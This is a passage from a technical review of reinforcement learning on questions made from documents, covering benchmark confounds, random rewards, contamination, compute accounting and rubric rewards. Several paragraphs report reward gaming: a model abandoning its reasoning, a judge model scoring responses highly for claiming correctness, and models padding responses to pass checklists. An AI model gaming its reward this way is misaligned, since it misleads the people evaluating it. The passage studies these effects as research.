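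But rewarding the log-probability improved the predictions only as much as ordinary supervised training did, and the model almost stopped reasoning, leaving only five tokens of formatting. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, even before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher probability for the reference answer, which would explain why the reasoning began to shrink. It grew back on short mathematics answers but never on proofs. Penalising short reasoning or holding the model close to its starting point kept the reasoning long but made the predictions worse.

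They have no complete explanation. One possibility is that a model can do some of its reasoning internally while writing a long answer. Another is that they stopped training too early. In JEPO, an earlier project with a related reward, the model eventually did better than supervised training on long answers after about ten times as much training.

Their log-probability method also differs from RLP by training the model directly on the reference answer as well as on the reasoning. This may matter because the model can then improve while ignoring its reasoning. RLP updates only the thoughts and predicts a single token, which makes its task more like a short answer than a proof. RLP's success is therefore weak evidence that the same reward would work on whole paragraphs.

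### Predicting the next chapter of a novel

Fiction is the test farthest from short answers. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) trained a model to plan the next chapter of a novel, using the real chapter as the reference. The model reads an outline of the story, a summary of the earlier chapters, notes on the three main characters, the previous chapter, and a short synopsis of the next one. It then reasons and writes a detailed plan.

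A frozen copy of the starting model calculates the perplexity of the real chapter with and without the plan. The reward depends on the percentage improvement:

| Fall in perplexity | Reward |
|---|---|
| Under 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

These thresholds look tiny because perplexity is an average over thousands of tokens, most of which depend on grammar and style rather than plot. For a 3,000-token chapter, a 2% fall in perplexity raises the log-probability of the whole text by about 61 nats. Before training, the plans of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model raised the real chapters' perplexity by an average of 0.06%.

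Because the scoring model stays frozen, the planner cannot raise its reward by memorising the chapters or changing how the scorer predicts them. It has to write a plan that helps the scorer predict the real chapter. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the model could learn the answers directly and drop the reasoning. Plans still earn more reward for predicting the author's style, and a chapter with a better plot than the original would earn no extra reward for it.

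Gurung and Lapata therefore asked people to compare chapters that the frozen model wrote from different plans. The judges preferred chapters based on the trained model's plans on almost every measure, including when the alternative came from a model with supervised training. The preference was stronger for science fiction and fantasy. This is better evidence than a lower perplexity because the judges compared the stories with each other, not with the originals. However, the data set has only 30 books, four of them for testing. The synopsis also told the model what should happen in the chapter, so the experiment tests how well the model can develop a given plot, not whether it can invent one.

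## What the reported gains do and do not show

Almost every method described so far raised benchmark scores, but a higher score can have several causes. The model may have learned new facts from the converted text, or become better at using facts it already had. It may only have learned to put its answers where the marking program reads them. It may also have picked up skills from the stronger model that wrote the questions, or recalled benchmark problems from its pretraining text. Experiments could test each of these explanations.

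| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| New facts | The model answers reworded questions about facts it could not produce before, even in hundreds of attempts |
| Better use of existing knowledge | Scores also rise on facts and subjects that the training questions did not cover |
| Answer format | The gain shrinks when the marking program accepts answers in any clear form |
| Help from the question writer | The gain shrinks when a weaker model writes the questions and worked examples |
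| Memorised benchmarks | The gain disappears on problems written after the model's pretraining |
| Habits the model already had | Random rewards produce a similar gain |

### Answers that the marking program can find

Most benchmark scores depend on a program that finds the final answer in the model's response. If the program searches only inside a box, a model that correctly writes "The correct answer is B" gets no credit. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much this affects the gains from RLVR. The study compared released models trained on mathematics with their base models and marked the same responses twice, first with programs copied from public code and then with a program that accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text.

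Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the copied programs measured an average gain of 22.5 points on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. The second program measured a gain of 4.0 points, so 82% of the reported gain came from the format. When language models read the full responses, the share attributed to format was 77%. Of the readable answers, 27% were boxed in the base models, compared with 58% after training.

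These percentages do not apply directly to other experiments. Lyu included only comparisons with a clear gain, and the share falls to 75% when every comparison with any change in score is included. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from the format. None of the models was trained on converted text.

Still, some results from converted text may have the same weakness. Ma and colleagues got more than 80% of General-Reasoner's improvement on MMLU-Pro by training on mathematics questions alone, and part of that gain may come from learning the answer format. The further 2 points from adding other subjects are harder to explain this way, because both trained models had practised stating a final answer. Cen and colleagues noticed that models sometimes failed to start answering after continued pretraining, so they gave those models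 the same warm-up as the Webscale-RL model. The Webscale-RL model's 3.4-point lead over the best continued-pretraining model is therefore better evidence than its 4.5-point gain over the original model.

As another check, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu propose in an online essay that a trained model should at least beat the base model prompted with a few worked examples, since the gain from those examples requires no training.

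### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Rewarding supposedly wrong answers also worked well, though Zhu and Kang's audit later cast doubt on that result. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from such rewards.

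Random rewards favour no response over another, so their effects should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, a part of GRPO that stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once the change exceeds a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to only 1.2% before the signal stops, whereas a token at 90% can rise to 100%. This imbalance can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code without running it, and random rewards raised the share of such responses from 65% to over 90%.

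Wu, Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none. These results strongly suggest that it had seen many of the MATH-500 problems in pretraining.

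Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers made the model worse quickly.

However, contamination cannot explain every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems with OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter open model. They trained versions of the model saved at different stages. Random rewards did little for versions saved during pretraining but sometimes greatly improved those saved after the next stage had begun, which used more carefully selected text.

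In one experiment, two of these versions trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. The later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, while the earlier one never finished above 9.5%. But the later version's average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points, so its best run overstates the usual effect.

Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Questions made from documents usually come with similar instructions, so some of their effect may be unrelated to the documents.

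*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checker errors, describes the cause of the random-reward gains as unresolved because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Developers can control for these gains without knowing their cause by training another copy of the model on the same converted questions with random rewards. Cen and colleagues do not report such a run for Webscale-RL.

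Contamination also matters for Webscale-RL because much of its average improvement came from MATH-500. Cen and colleagues could remove benchmark problems from their own questions but not from Qwen's pretraining text. Wu and colleagues found that the general 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 completed 21.2% of the shortened MATH-500 problems. They did not test the 3-billion-parameter model that Webscale-RL used, but it may have memorised some of the problems too.

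### Which methods work outside the Qwen family

These findings make results from a single model family less convincing, especially in mathematics. Cen and colleagues trained only Qwen2.5-3B, and Dong and colleagues started RPT from a Qwen model. The main results for General-Reasoner, VeriFree and PretrainZero also come from Qwen models.

Other methods have some support from a second model family. Guo and colleagues' rewritten distractors helped both a Llama and a Qwen model, and Li and colleagues' sentence prediction and RLPR also improved Llama models. *RLP* also reports gains for NVIDIA's Nemotron. But Park and colleagues' English medical questions raised Korean scores only for their Llama model, and Knowledge-to-Verification failed on a base version of Llama. Testing a second family helps to rule out quirks of Qwen, but those models may also have memorised benchmarks.

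### More reliable answers or new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They often compare two measures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right, while pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that answers a question correctly 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@256 of over 99%. Training that raises its success rate to 80% makes it far more useful, but the model could already produce the answer.

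Training can also raise pass@1 while reducing the number of questions a model can ever solve. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 questions, and after training it has a 90% chance on 60 of them but never solves the other 40.

| Measure | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 10% | 54% |
| Pass@4 | 34% | 60% |
| Pass@16 | 81% | 60% |
| Pass@64 | Over 99% | 60% |

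Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained on mathematics, code and questions about images did better than their starting models when given few attempts, but worse when given many. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

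Wrong reasoning can lead to a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 school mathematics problems in less than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one of its solutions used sound reasoning. They conclude that current RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it can already produce.

The test does not work as well for the multiple-choice benchmarks common in research on converted text. With ten options, as in MMLU-Pro, random guessing gives a pass@16 of 81%, so a base model could catch up by guessing, even without the relevant knowledge. Researchers would need to use questions with free-form answers or read the model's reasoning.

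### How pretraining and reinforcement learning combine

A July 2026 chess experiment gives some support to both views. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues trained language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then fine-tuned the models on examples that compared possible continuations, and used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model got a reward only if it found every correct move in a puzzle.

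The experiments used chess, which made it possible to control everything the models had learned and check each move exactly. Pass@1 rose with reinforcement learning throughout. Pass@16 improved for the smallest model in the main comparison but stayed almost flat for larger ones, and sometimes fell slightly.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes strengthened correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced wrong moves. A small change in average pass@16 can therefore combine improvements on some problems with losses on others.

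Longer pretraining made models improve faster during reinforcement learning and score higher after it. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the share of the total compute budget best spent on reinforcement learning grew from 5% to 32% as the budget increased.

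The chess results suggest that the same converted questions may help one model much more than another, depending on its pretraining, and that reinforcement learning works best as a supplement to ordinary training on documents. The comparison is limited because the rules of chess are fixed, so a model can find a better move without learning a new fact about the world.

### New facts or better recall

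In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether reinforcement learning teaches facts. They trained models from three families to answer factual questions without writing out their reasoning, and removed test questions about the same facts as the training questions. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

| Model | Before training | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
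|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 29.5 | 46.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8 | 25.4 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 23.7 | 34.1 |

Since the test facts did not appear in training, the models must have become better at recalling what they already knew. The untrained models could usually find the same answers in 256 attempts. Supervised training improved accuracy on the training questions but hardly carried over to new ones.

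A model was more likely to answer a question correctly after training if it could already recall the answer easily. Yang, Zang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training and looked at the questions where the model's most probable answer was wrong. When at least 65 of the samples were right, the trained model answered about 84% of these questions correctly. The figure was about 52% when 9 to 16 samples were right, and 6% to 13% when none were.

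A model that fails a question in 128 attempts may still have a small chance of answering it correctly later. Such questions made up only 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full improvement. Correct answers occasionally turned up in the rollouts, and training reinforced them. A filter that removes every question a model always gets wrong could therefore discard some of the most useful ones.

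The models did not clearly improve on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions on which they started at around 4% to 5%. On such questions, models may produce too few correct answers for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

The experiment provides limited evidence about learning from documents. Yang, Zang and colleagues removed the training facts from the test, which ruled out memorisation as an explanation for the gains but left open how well a model retains the facts in its training questions. They also used existing question sets rather than questions made from documents.

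A direct test would use events that happened after a model's pretraining. Researchers could write questions about some of these events, train the model on them, and then ask it about the same events in different words. They could also train another copy on the source documents to see which copy learned more. The experiments on converted text described so far did not include this test.

Such a test would also need questions that reverse the facts, because a model fine-tuned on "A is B" does not necessarily learn that "B is A", according to the literature review in *The Future of Facts* (2026). The review also reports that fine-tuning teaches new facts slowly and can lead a model to make up others.

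Reinforcement learning would also be a slow way to teach a model a new minister's name, because the reward indicates only whether the model's answer was right. If the model guesses the name correctly once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 rollouts has about a 1.6% chance of including it. In ordinary training, the name appears in the text every time. Reinforcement learning could still teach the name, but only if the model eventually guessed it.

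Another result suggests that new knowledge is not the main source of the gains. *RLP* includes an experiment in which Qwen3-1.7B was trained on only the mathematics or only the science in the same collection.

| Training text | Mathematics | Science, most probable answer | Science, sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 34.5 | 32.1 |
| Mathematics only | 48.2 | 41.6 | 36.8 |
| Science only | 49.2 | 39.7 | 38.3 |

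Training on questions from mathematical text raised science scores about as much as training on questions from scientific text, and scientific text raised mathematics scores slightly more than mathematical text did. The model probably didn't learn much science from mathematics questions. It more likely learned to reason before answering or to state its answers more clearly.

### Help from the model that wrote the questions

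A stronger model that turns documents into questions can help by choosing what to ask, supplying wrong options and sometimes judging the answers. In Webscale-RL, GPT-4.1 also wrote the reasoning that the smaller model was trained to imitate during its warm-up.

This distillation may add abilities that reinforcement learning does not. Yue and colleagues found that models trained on a stronger model's reasoning could solve problems that their base models did not solve even with many attempts. A method that combines the two could therefore add new abilities, even if its reinforcement learning stage only made existing ones more reliable.

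Webscale-RL does not include a test of the warm-up alone, which would separate its effect from that of the reinforcement learning. Cen and colleagues also claim that their method depends less on a strong question writer, but they did not test this by comparing different writers.

Other experiments show that a stronger model is not always needed to write the questions. Guo and colleagues' small models improved after rewriting their own distractors, and PretrainZero's model improved after choosing which parts of the text to blank out. RPT and RLP need no question writer, although RPT's starting model had already learned from a stronger model.

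In General-Reasoner, people wrote the answers, but Gemini selected the questions and supplied the verdicts that the checker was trained to imitate. VeriFree did about as well without the checker, so imitating Gemini's verdicts was apparently not essential, though Gemini's choice of questions may still have helped.

### What the cost figures count

Efficiency claims depend heavily on what researchers count. Cen and colleagues say that Webscale-RL can match continued pretraining with up to 100 times fewer tokens. On MMLU-Pro, training on questions from about 10 million tokens of documents matched continued pretraining on 1 billion tokens. They counted the tokens in the source documents for both methods, although the reinforcement learning model is never given those documents.

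This measures how much source text the method needs, which matters if good documents are scarce. It doesn't count most of the computation, which goes into filtering the documents, writing and checking the questions, and generating and judging 16 responses to each question.

The full run used 150,000 questions. If they came from about 100 million tokens of documents, 10 million tokens would yield about 15,000 questions, and the model would write about 240,000 responses to them. At an assumed average of 400 tokens per response, it would generate about 96 million tokens. Counting those tokens would reduce the method's advantage over 1 billion tokens of pretraining from 100 times to about 10, before including the question writing, the judging or the computation for the updates. Developers can reuse finished questions for other models, so the work of writing them matters less over time.

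*RLP* includes the rollouts in its comparison with continued pretraining. It estimates the equivalent number of training tokens as

$$T = n \times l \times b \times s + T_{\text{input}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of thoughts per document (16), $b$ is the number of documents per update (512), and $s$ is the number of updates (200). The sequence length $l$ is about 3,700 tokens, since documents averaged about 1,660 tokens and thoughts could have up to 2,048. Multiplying these and adding the 170 million input tokens gives about 6.2 billion tokens, close to the 6 billion that the paper used for continued pretraining.

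RLP still did better at this compute budget, which makes its efficiency claim stronger than Webscale-RL's. The compute estimate could be too high or too low, because it overcounts the compute used to generate tokens but does not separately count the later pass over the thoughts to update the model.

In other papers, Yuan, Wang and colleagues report the chip-hours they spent making questions, while Lu and colleagues report chip-hours and steps for training. The table compares several of the main experiments.

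| Method | Model size | Main baseline | What the comparison counts | Type of evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webscale-RL | 3B | Continued pretraining | Tokens in source documents | Multiple-choice, short-answer, executed code |
| General-Reasoner | 4B to 14B | Mathematics questions alone, or a rule-based checker | Training steps when comparing checkers | Multiple-choice, short-answer |
| Golden Goose | 1.5B and 4B | More training on old questions | Chip-hours or training steps | Multiple-choice, short-answer, executed code |
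| RPT | 14B | Starting model, or next-token training | Training compute, for its own progress only | Next-token accuracy, multiple-choice, short-answer |
| Li and colleagues' sentence prediction | 3B to 8B | Supervised starting model | No equal-cost baseline | Multiple-choice, short-answer |
| RLP | 1.7B to 14B | Continued pretraining | Input tokens, or estimated compute with rollouts | Multiple-choice, short-answer |
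| VeriFree | 1.7B to 8B | Trained checker | Same type of questions, without a checker model | Mainly multiple-choice |
| Gurung and Lapata's story planning | 7B | Supervised training | No equal-cost baseline | Open-ended writing judged by people |

Even an equal-compute comparison depends on the choice of baseline. RLP beat continued pretraining. Tang and colleagues found that their supervised baseline, which used less compute, beat token and sentence prediction, but they did not compare it with RLP, so it is unclear whether it would beat RLP too.

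### Use in production models

Developers have disclosed little about whether they use converted text for reinforcement learning in their commercial models. Several of these methods come from companies that release models, including NVIDIA, Tencent, Microsoft and Salesforce, but a company's paper on a method does not show that its products use it.

NVIDIA's Nemotron experiment comes fairly close to production because it started from an unfinished version of one of the company's own models. But the finished version had ordinary pretraining throughout, so the model trained with RLP was an experimental branch. *RLP* does not say that NVIDIA adopted the method for a released model.

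Li and colleagues took curated questions from another Tencent model's pretraining data. This suggests that developers may use collections of questions in ordinary pretraining, without any reinforcement learning.

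## How much of a text's knowledge the questions reach

In most of the benchmarks behind these results, the answer is a letter, a number or a short phrase, so a higher score doesn't show how much of a document the training used. The Corn Laws passage contains a date, a name, a causal explanation, a disputed judgement and a piece of advice, some of which are much easier to reward than others.

### The Corn Laws passage, claim by claim

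The table shows what each method could reward for each claim.

| Claim | Short-answer question | Multiple-choice question | Predicting the text | Raising the text's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in June 1846 | Giving the date | Picking the date | Predicting the date | Recalling the date |
| The prime minister was Sir Robert Peel | Giving the name | Picking the name | Predicting the name | Recalling the name |
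| The crop failure hastened the repeal because the duties kept out cheap grain | One part, such as "the potato" | Picking the explanation from nine options | Single words, or a paraphrase that a judge model accepts | Reasoning that makes the author's explanation more likely |
| Historians disagree about how much the famine mattered | One part, such as the name of the League | Picking the author's account of the dispute | Single words, or an accepted paraphrase | Reasoning that anticipates the dispute |
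| A leader should win over his party before a crisis | One part, such as "its members" | Picking the author's advice | Single words, or an accepted paraphrase | Reasoning that anticipates the advice |

Every method can handle dates and names. Short-answer questions cover only part of an explanation. The other methods can use all of it, but they reward the model for recognising or anticipating what the author wrote. None of them has the model write its own explanation and then checks whether that explanation is sound.

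The dispute between historians is even harder to cover with checkable questions. A question writer could ask which organisation's campaign some historians emphasise, and a program could check the answer, "the Anti-Corn Law League". Knowing who holds which view is historical knowledge, but a history essay would also have to weigh the two views, and the passage contains no reference answer for that.

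The advice, by contrast, is too easy to present as fact. The question "Whom should a leader win over before reversing a central promise of his party?" has a short answer that the passage supports, so it could pass a grounding check. Training would then reward that answer as if an opinion based on one case in 1846 were as certain as the date.

### Three meanings of "verified"

A "verified" answer can mean one that agrees with the source text, one that a judge model accepts, or one that is true. The answer "Sir Robert Peel" meets all three criteria, but when the source is mistaken or out of date, an answer can agree with it and still be false.

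Suppose a question writer uses a 1990s astronomy textbook to ask how many planets orbit the Sun. The reference answer is nine, but the right answer today is eight because astronomers reclassified Pluto as a dwarf planet in 2006.

| Answer | Agrees with the textbook | Judge model's verdict | True today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine | Yes | Accepts | No |
| Eight | No | Probably rejects | Yes |
| Eight, because Pluto no longer counts | No | May accept, using its own knowledge | Yes |
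| Ten, and this answer has been checked | No | May accept, trusting the claim | No |

A string rule would reward only "nine". A judge model might use information about Pluto from its training to overrule the textbook, but it could also overrule correct references. The last row also describes a real risk. *OPD Before RL* (2026), a paper on training with scoring criteria, describes a judge model that could give responses high scores for claiming to be correct.

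Neither Webscale-RL's document filter nor its grounding check, which Cen and colleagues call "correctness verification", tests whether a page is true or up to date. Their example article on Alterna Bank lists two locations in Gatineau, Quebec. If the bank closed one, a question with the answer "two" would still pass every check. Lu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with Golden Goose, whose questions may inherit biases from the source text.

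Using many documents should reduce the damage. A model trained on questions from hundreds of astronomy pages would be rewarded for "eight" more often than for "nine" if most of the pages were recent. This doesn't help with mistakes that many pages repeat.

Reference answers in mathematics can also be wrong, but a reader can check that 17 × 24 is 408 by redoing the calculation. Checking whether Parliament really acted in June requires a source other than the Corn Laws passage.

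### What drops out before training

A document's contents pass through several filters before they can affect a model, and each filter favours some kinds of knowledge over others.

The first check removes documents that do not make sense on their own. Cen and colleagues do not report how many it rejected. Each document could produce at most three questions, one for each of up to three personas, so about a million documents could have produced at most three million questions. The final 1.2 million are 40% of that and must have come from at least 400,000 documents. The shortfall could be due to rejected documents, documents with fewer than three personas, or questions that failed the later checks.

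Requiring documents to be self-contained probably excludes some of the writing with the most argument, such as replies to earlier articles and court judgments that depend on other cases.

The limit on answer length removes much more of what a document contains. Cen and colleagues do not break down their answers by type, but Chandak and colleagues provide one of the few counts, for forecasting questions made from news articles. About 88,000 of their 150,500 questions, nearly 60%, had numerical answers, and the team later removed those questions. Apparently, a model that has to write questions with definite answers often writes ones with numerical answers.

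Knowledge-to-Verification shows how much a short answer can leave out. For their legal questions, Yuan, Wang and colleagues took a collection of questions and free-form answers about law, which they describe as unverifiable, joined them into plain text, and made fill-in-the-blank questions from it. An answer explaining when a tenant may withhold rent might become a sentence with the name of a statute missing. A program can check that name, but the legal explanation is no more verifiable than before, although the team presents the process as converting unverifiable data into verifiable data.

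The last filter is difficulty. It keeps mainly knowledge that the model has only partly mastered, which is sensible for training.

A disputed question can pass this filter because it looks moderately difficult. Suppose a model attributes the repeal of the Corn Laws to the famine in four of eight attempts and to Peel's belief in free trade in the other four. If the reference answer is the famine, GRPO trains the model to favour one side of a debate that the source text leaves open.

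### Many topics, few kinds of answer

Webscale-RL covers more topics than most reinforcement learning data sets. Over 8.6% of its questions (roughly 103,000) are about lifestyle, and over 3.3% (roughly 40,000) are about commerce. Cen and colleagues point out that such subjects are rare in other data sets but essential for a general-purpose assistant.

The pipeline assigns these labels to documents before it writes any questions, so the labels describe topics rather than kinds of answer. For example, a page about running might lead to a question about the length of a marathon, while a person asking an assistant about running is more likely to want to know how to train with a sore knee. Both questions belong under lifestyle, but only the first has an answer that fits the pipeline.

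Cen and colleagues also measured diversity by comparing 5,000 questions from Webscale-RL with 5,000 from Nemotron, a large data set that consists mainly of mathematics, code and science. They used a language model to turn each question into a vector and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. The Webscale-RL questions were spread more evenly, while Nemotron's formed clusters. This supports the claim that Webscale-RL covers more subjects. But the comparison left out the answers, so it cannot show whether the questions ask only for names or also for explanations and advice.

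Sorting a sample of a few hundred questions by whether the answer is a name, a number, a reason, a judgement or a recommendation would be more informative and would take little work.

### Choosing a step and writing an argument

Golden Goose is the best evidence that these methods make new kinds of knowledge checkable. It can use complete proofs and multi-paragraph textbook answers in medicine and economics without shortening them to a phrase. Lu and colleagues suggest law and medicine as the next subjects, because both have plenty of professional literature and few questions with checkable answers.

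One objection is that choosing a step is much easier than producing an argument. A model that fills a gap in a proof is given the steps before and after it. To write the whole proof, it would have to find a strategy, choose the necessary steps and detect any that were missing.

Supporters can reply that answering a well-made multiple-choice question takes some of the same reasoning, and that training on these questions also raised scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks that aren't multiple choice. But those mathematics benchmarks mostly check a final answer. Lu and colleagues do not report testing whether the model got better at writing proofs, which would be the most direct evidence.

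Predicting text covers more knowledge than checkable questions do, because it can use any document, including one with no checkable facts. But it rewards a model equally for predicting good and bad advice.

Ordinary pretraining has the same weakness, and models still learn a lot from it. Sound arguments may also be easier to predict by reasoning than bad ones, since each step follows from the ones before. Over many documents, the reward could then favour good reasoning even though it doesn't check individual arguments. These are reasonable arguments for training models by prediction, but anyone who relies on them can no longer claim that the reward verifies what the text says.

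Examiners regularly mark essays on disputed questions, such as why Peel acted, by checking whether the essay presents the evidence fairly and whether its conclusion follows. Comparing the essay with a single reference answer checks neither. Supporters could argue that no program can be expected to know why Peel acted if historians cannot agree, but examiners can mark the essay without settling that question.

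The objectors are right about what the reward checks, but their objection would matter much less if practice on fragments also improved complete answers. Experiments can test whether it does.

### From checkable questions to conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the most useful experiment on this in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, with the same algorithm and number of updates, and varied only the prompts and the reward. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, General-Reasoner's questions from the web, or open-ended requests. The reward came from either a checker that compared the final answer with a reference answer or a reward model that scored the whole response without one.

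AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test open-ended conversation. In both, a judge model compares the trained model's responses with another model's, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the trained model wins.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions | Checker | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
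| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Open-ended requests | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on checkable questions also clearly improved the model's conversational ability. Compared with training on open-ended requests with a reward model, training on web questions with a checker produced about half the gain on AlpacaEval 2 and three quarters of the gain on Arena-Hard. Some of this improvement may come from the model simply learning to respond as an assistant should. Base models often fail to do this, and almost any training on answering questions might correct it.

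Training on more checkable questions from more subjects apparently does not make a model much better at conversation. A model trained on web questions scored 5.2 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.7 points higher on Arena-Hard than one trained on mathematics questions. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, the model trained on web questions scored 3.1 and 2.1 points lower. General-Reasoner's own 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 46 times as many questions, scored 30.3 and 65.0 on the two benchmarks, about the same as the small mathematics run.

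With the same web questions as prompts, a reward that scored the whole response added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.8 on Arena-Hard over one that scored only the final answer. The questions left room for better or worse explanations, but the final-answer checker did not measure the difference.

A reward model trained on human preferences may favor the same kinds of answers as the judge model, which would exaggerate the reward model's advantage. Yin and colleagues repeated part of the test with another judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The lead of open-ended requests over web questions on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 26.1 points to 10.5. On Arena-Hard, web questions and mathematics were level.

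Another model, trained first on web questions and then on open-ended requests, scored 81.6 on Arena-Hard, slightly above the 79.4 for training on open-ended requests alone. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored only 50.1, compared with 61.2, even though it had trained for twice as long. Training on checkable questions first therefore does not always prepare a model well for open-ended training.

### Writing, medicine and law

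Writing made up about a quarter of ChatGPT use and about 40% of work-related messages in a study cited by Zhang and colleagues. Their method, in which a model chooses the better of two responses, had uneven results on creative writing. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 75.7 on one creative-writing benchmark when trained with this method, compared with 69.5 with reward-model training. A model of the same size that did not reason before answering scored 57.4, compared with 57.7. These results are only indirect evidence about questions made from documents, because the questions in this method came from recorded preferences.

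Gurung and Lapata's experiment with novels is still the best evidence that a text can teach long-form writing. But its reward used the probability of an entire chapter, so it does not show that short questions would have the same effect.

Programs can check some features of long texts, though not usually the ones that matter most. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a model whose writing had drifted away from human habits in sentence length, paragraphs and semicolon use. Adding rewards that a program could calculate moved these features back towards human writing, but the quality scores given by a language model did not change.

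Medicine and law have even less direct evidence. Yuan, Wang and colleagues tested their medical and legal models on exam-style questions, and also tested the legal model on LawBench. They report accuracy, which does not show how well either model would advise a patient or client.

Exam scores may be a poor measure of how well a model handles medical consultations. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports results for a version of Qwen3-4B trained to imitate sample responses to medical requests. Its score rose from 26.1 to 35.1 on HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, but fell from 65.2 to 59.5 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. If a model can improve at consultations while getting worse at exams, better exam scores do not guarantee better consultations. A direct test would be to train a model on short questions from medical documents and have doctors compare its advice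 with the original model's.

### Replacing the answer with a rubric

The main attempt to reach explanations and advice replaces the single reference answer with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. A document can supply the criteria. For the request "Explain why Parliament repealed the Corn Laws", a question writer could make this rubric from the example passage:

| Criterion | Weight |
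|---|---|
| Explains how the duties kept out cheap grain during the shortage | 3 |
| Notes that historians disagree about the famine's importance | 2 |
| Names Sir Robert Peel | 1 |
| Names the Anti-Corn Law League | 1 |
| Mentions the opposition votes | 1 |
| Treats the famine as the only cause | −2 |

A judge model decides whether the response meets each criterion. The usual reward, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces to *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), is a weighted sum:

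$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

$w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Values below 0 count as 0. A response that explains the duties and notes the disagreement gets $5/8$, or about 0.63, without having to match anyone's wording.

This rubric covers the explanation and the dispute, which short answers could not. But the source text is now only a guide to what to look for. A language model chooses the criteria and their weights, and the judge model decides whether a response has explained the duties or only mentioned them. The reward depends more on the judge as the criteria depend more on the quality of an argument.

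The checklists in Knowledge-to-Verification draw even less directly on the source text. Yuan, Wang and colleagues wrote general criteria based on the scoring guides for Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. A language model then adapted the criteria to each question using the question and its answer, without the original document.

When the checklist counted even if the final answer was wrong, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 72.2% on the medical exam questions and from 43.3% to 35.1% on LawBench. The model again satisfied the checklist by writing longer responses. Requiring a correct final answer had limited the effect of the judge's mistakes, but this isn't possible for open-ended requests because they have no fixed answer.

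### Higher rubric scores and worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured what happens without that safeguard. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical rubrics from the RubricHub collection, then scored it on HealthBench with two sets of criteria. The first set contained detailed criteria for each case, which resemble the training rubrics. The second set, written by practising clinicians, covered whether the response got the important decision right. The model had not trained on this second set.

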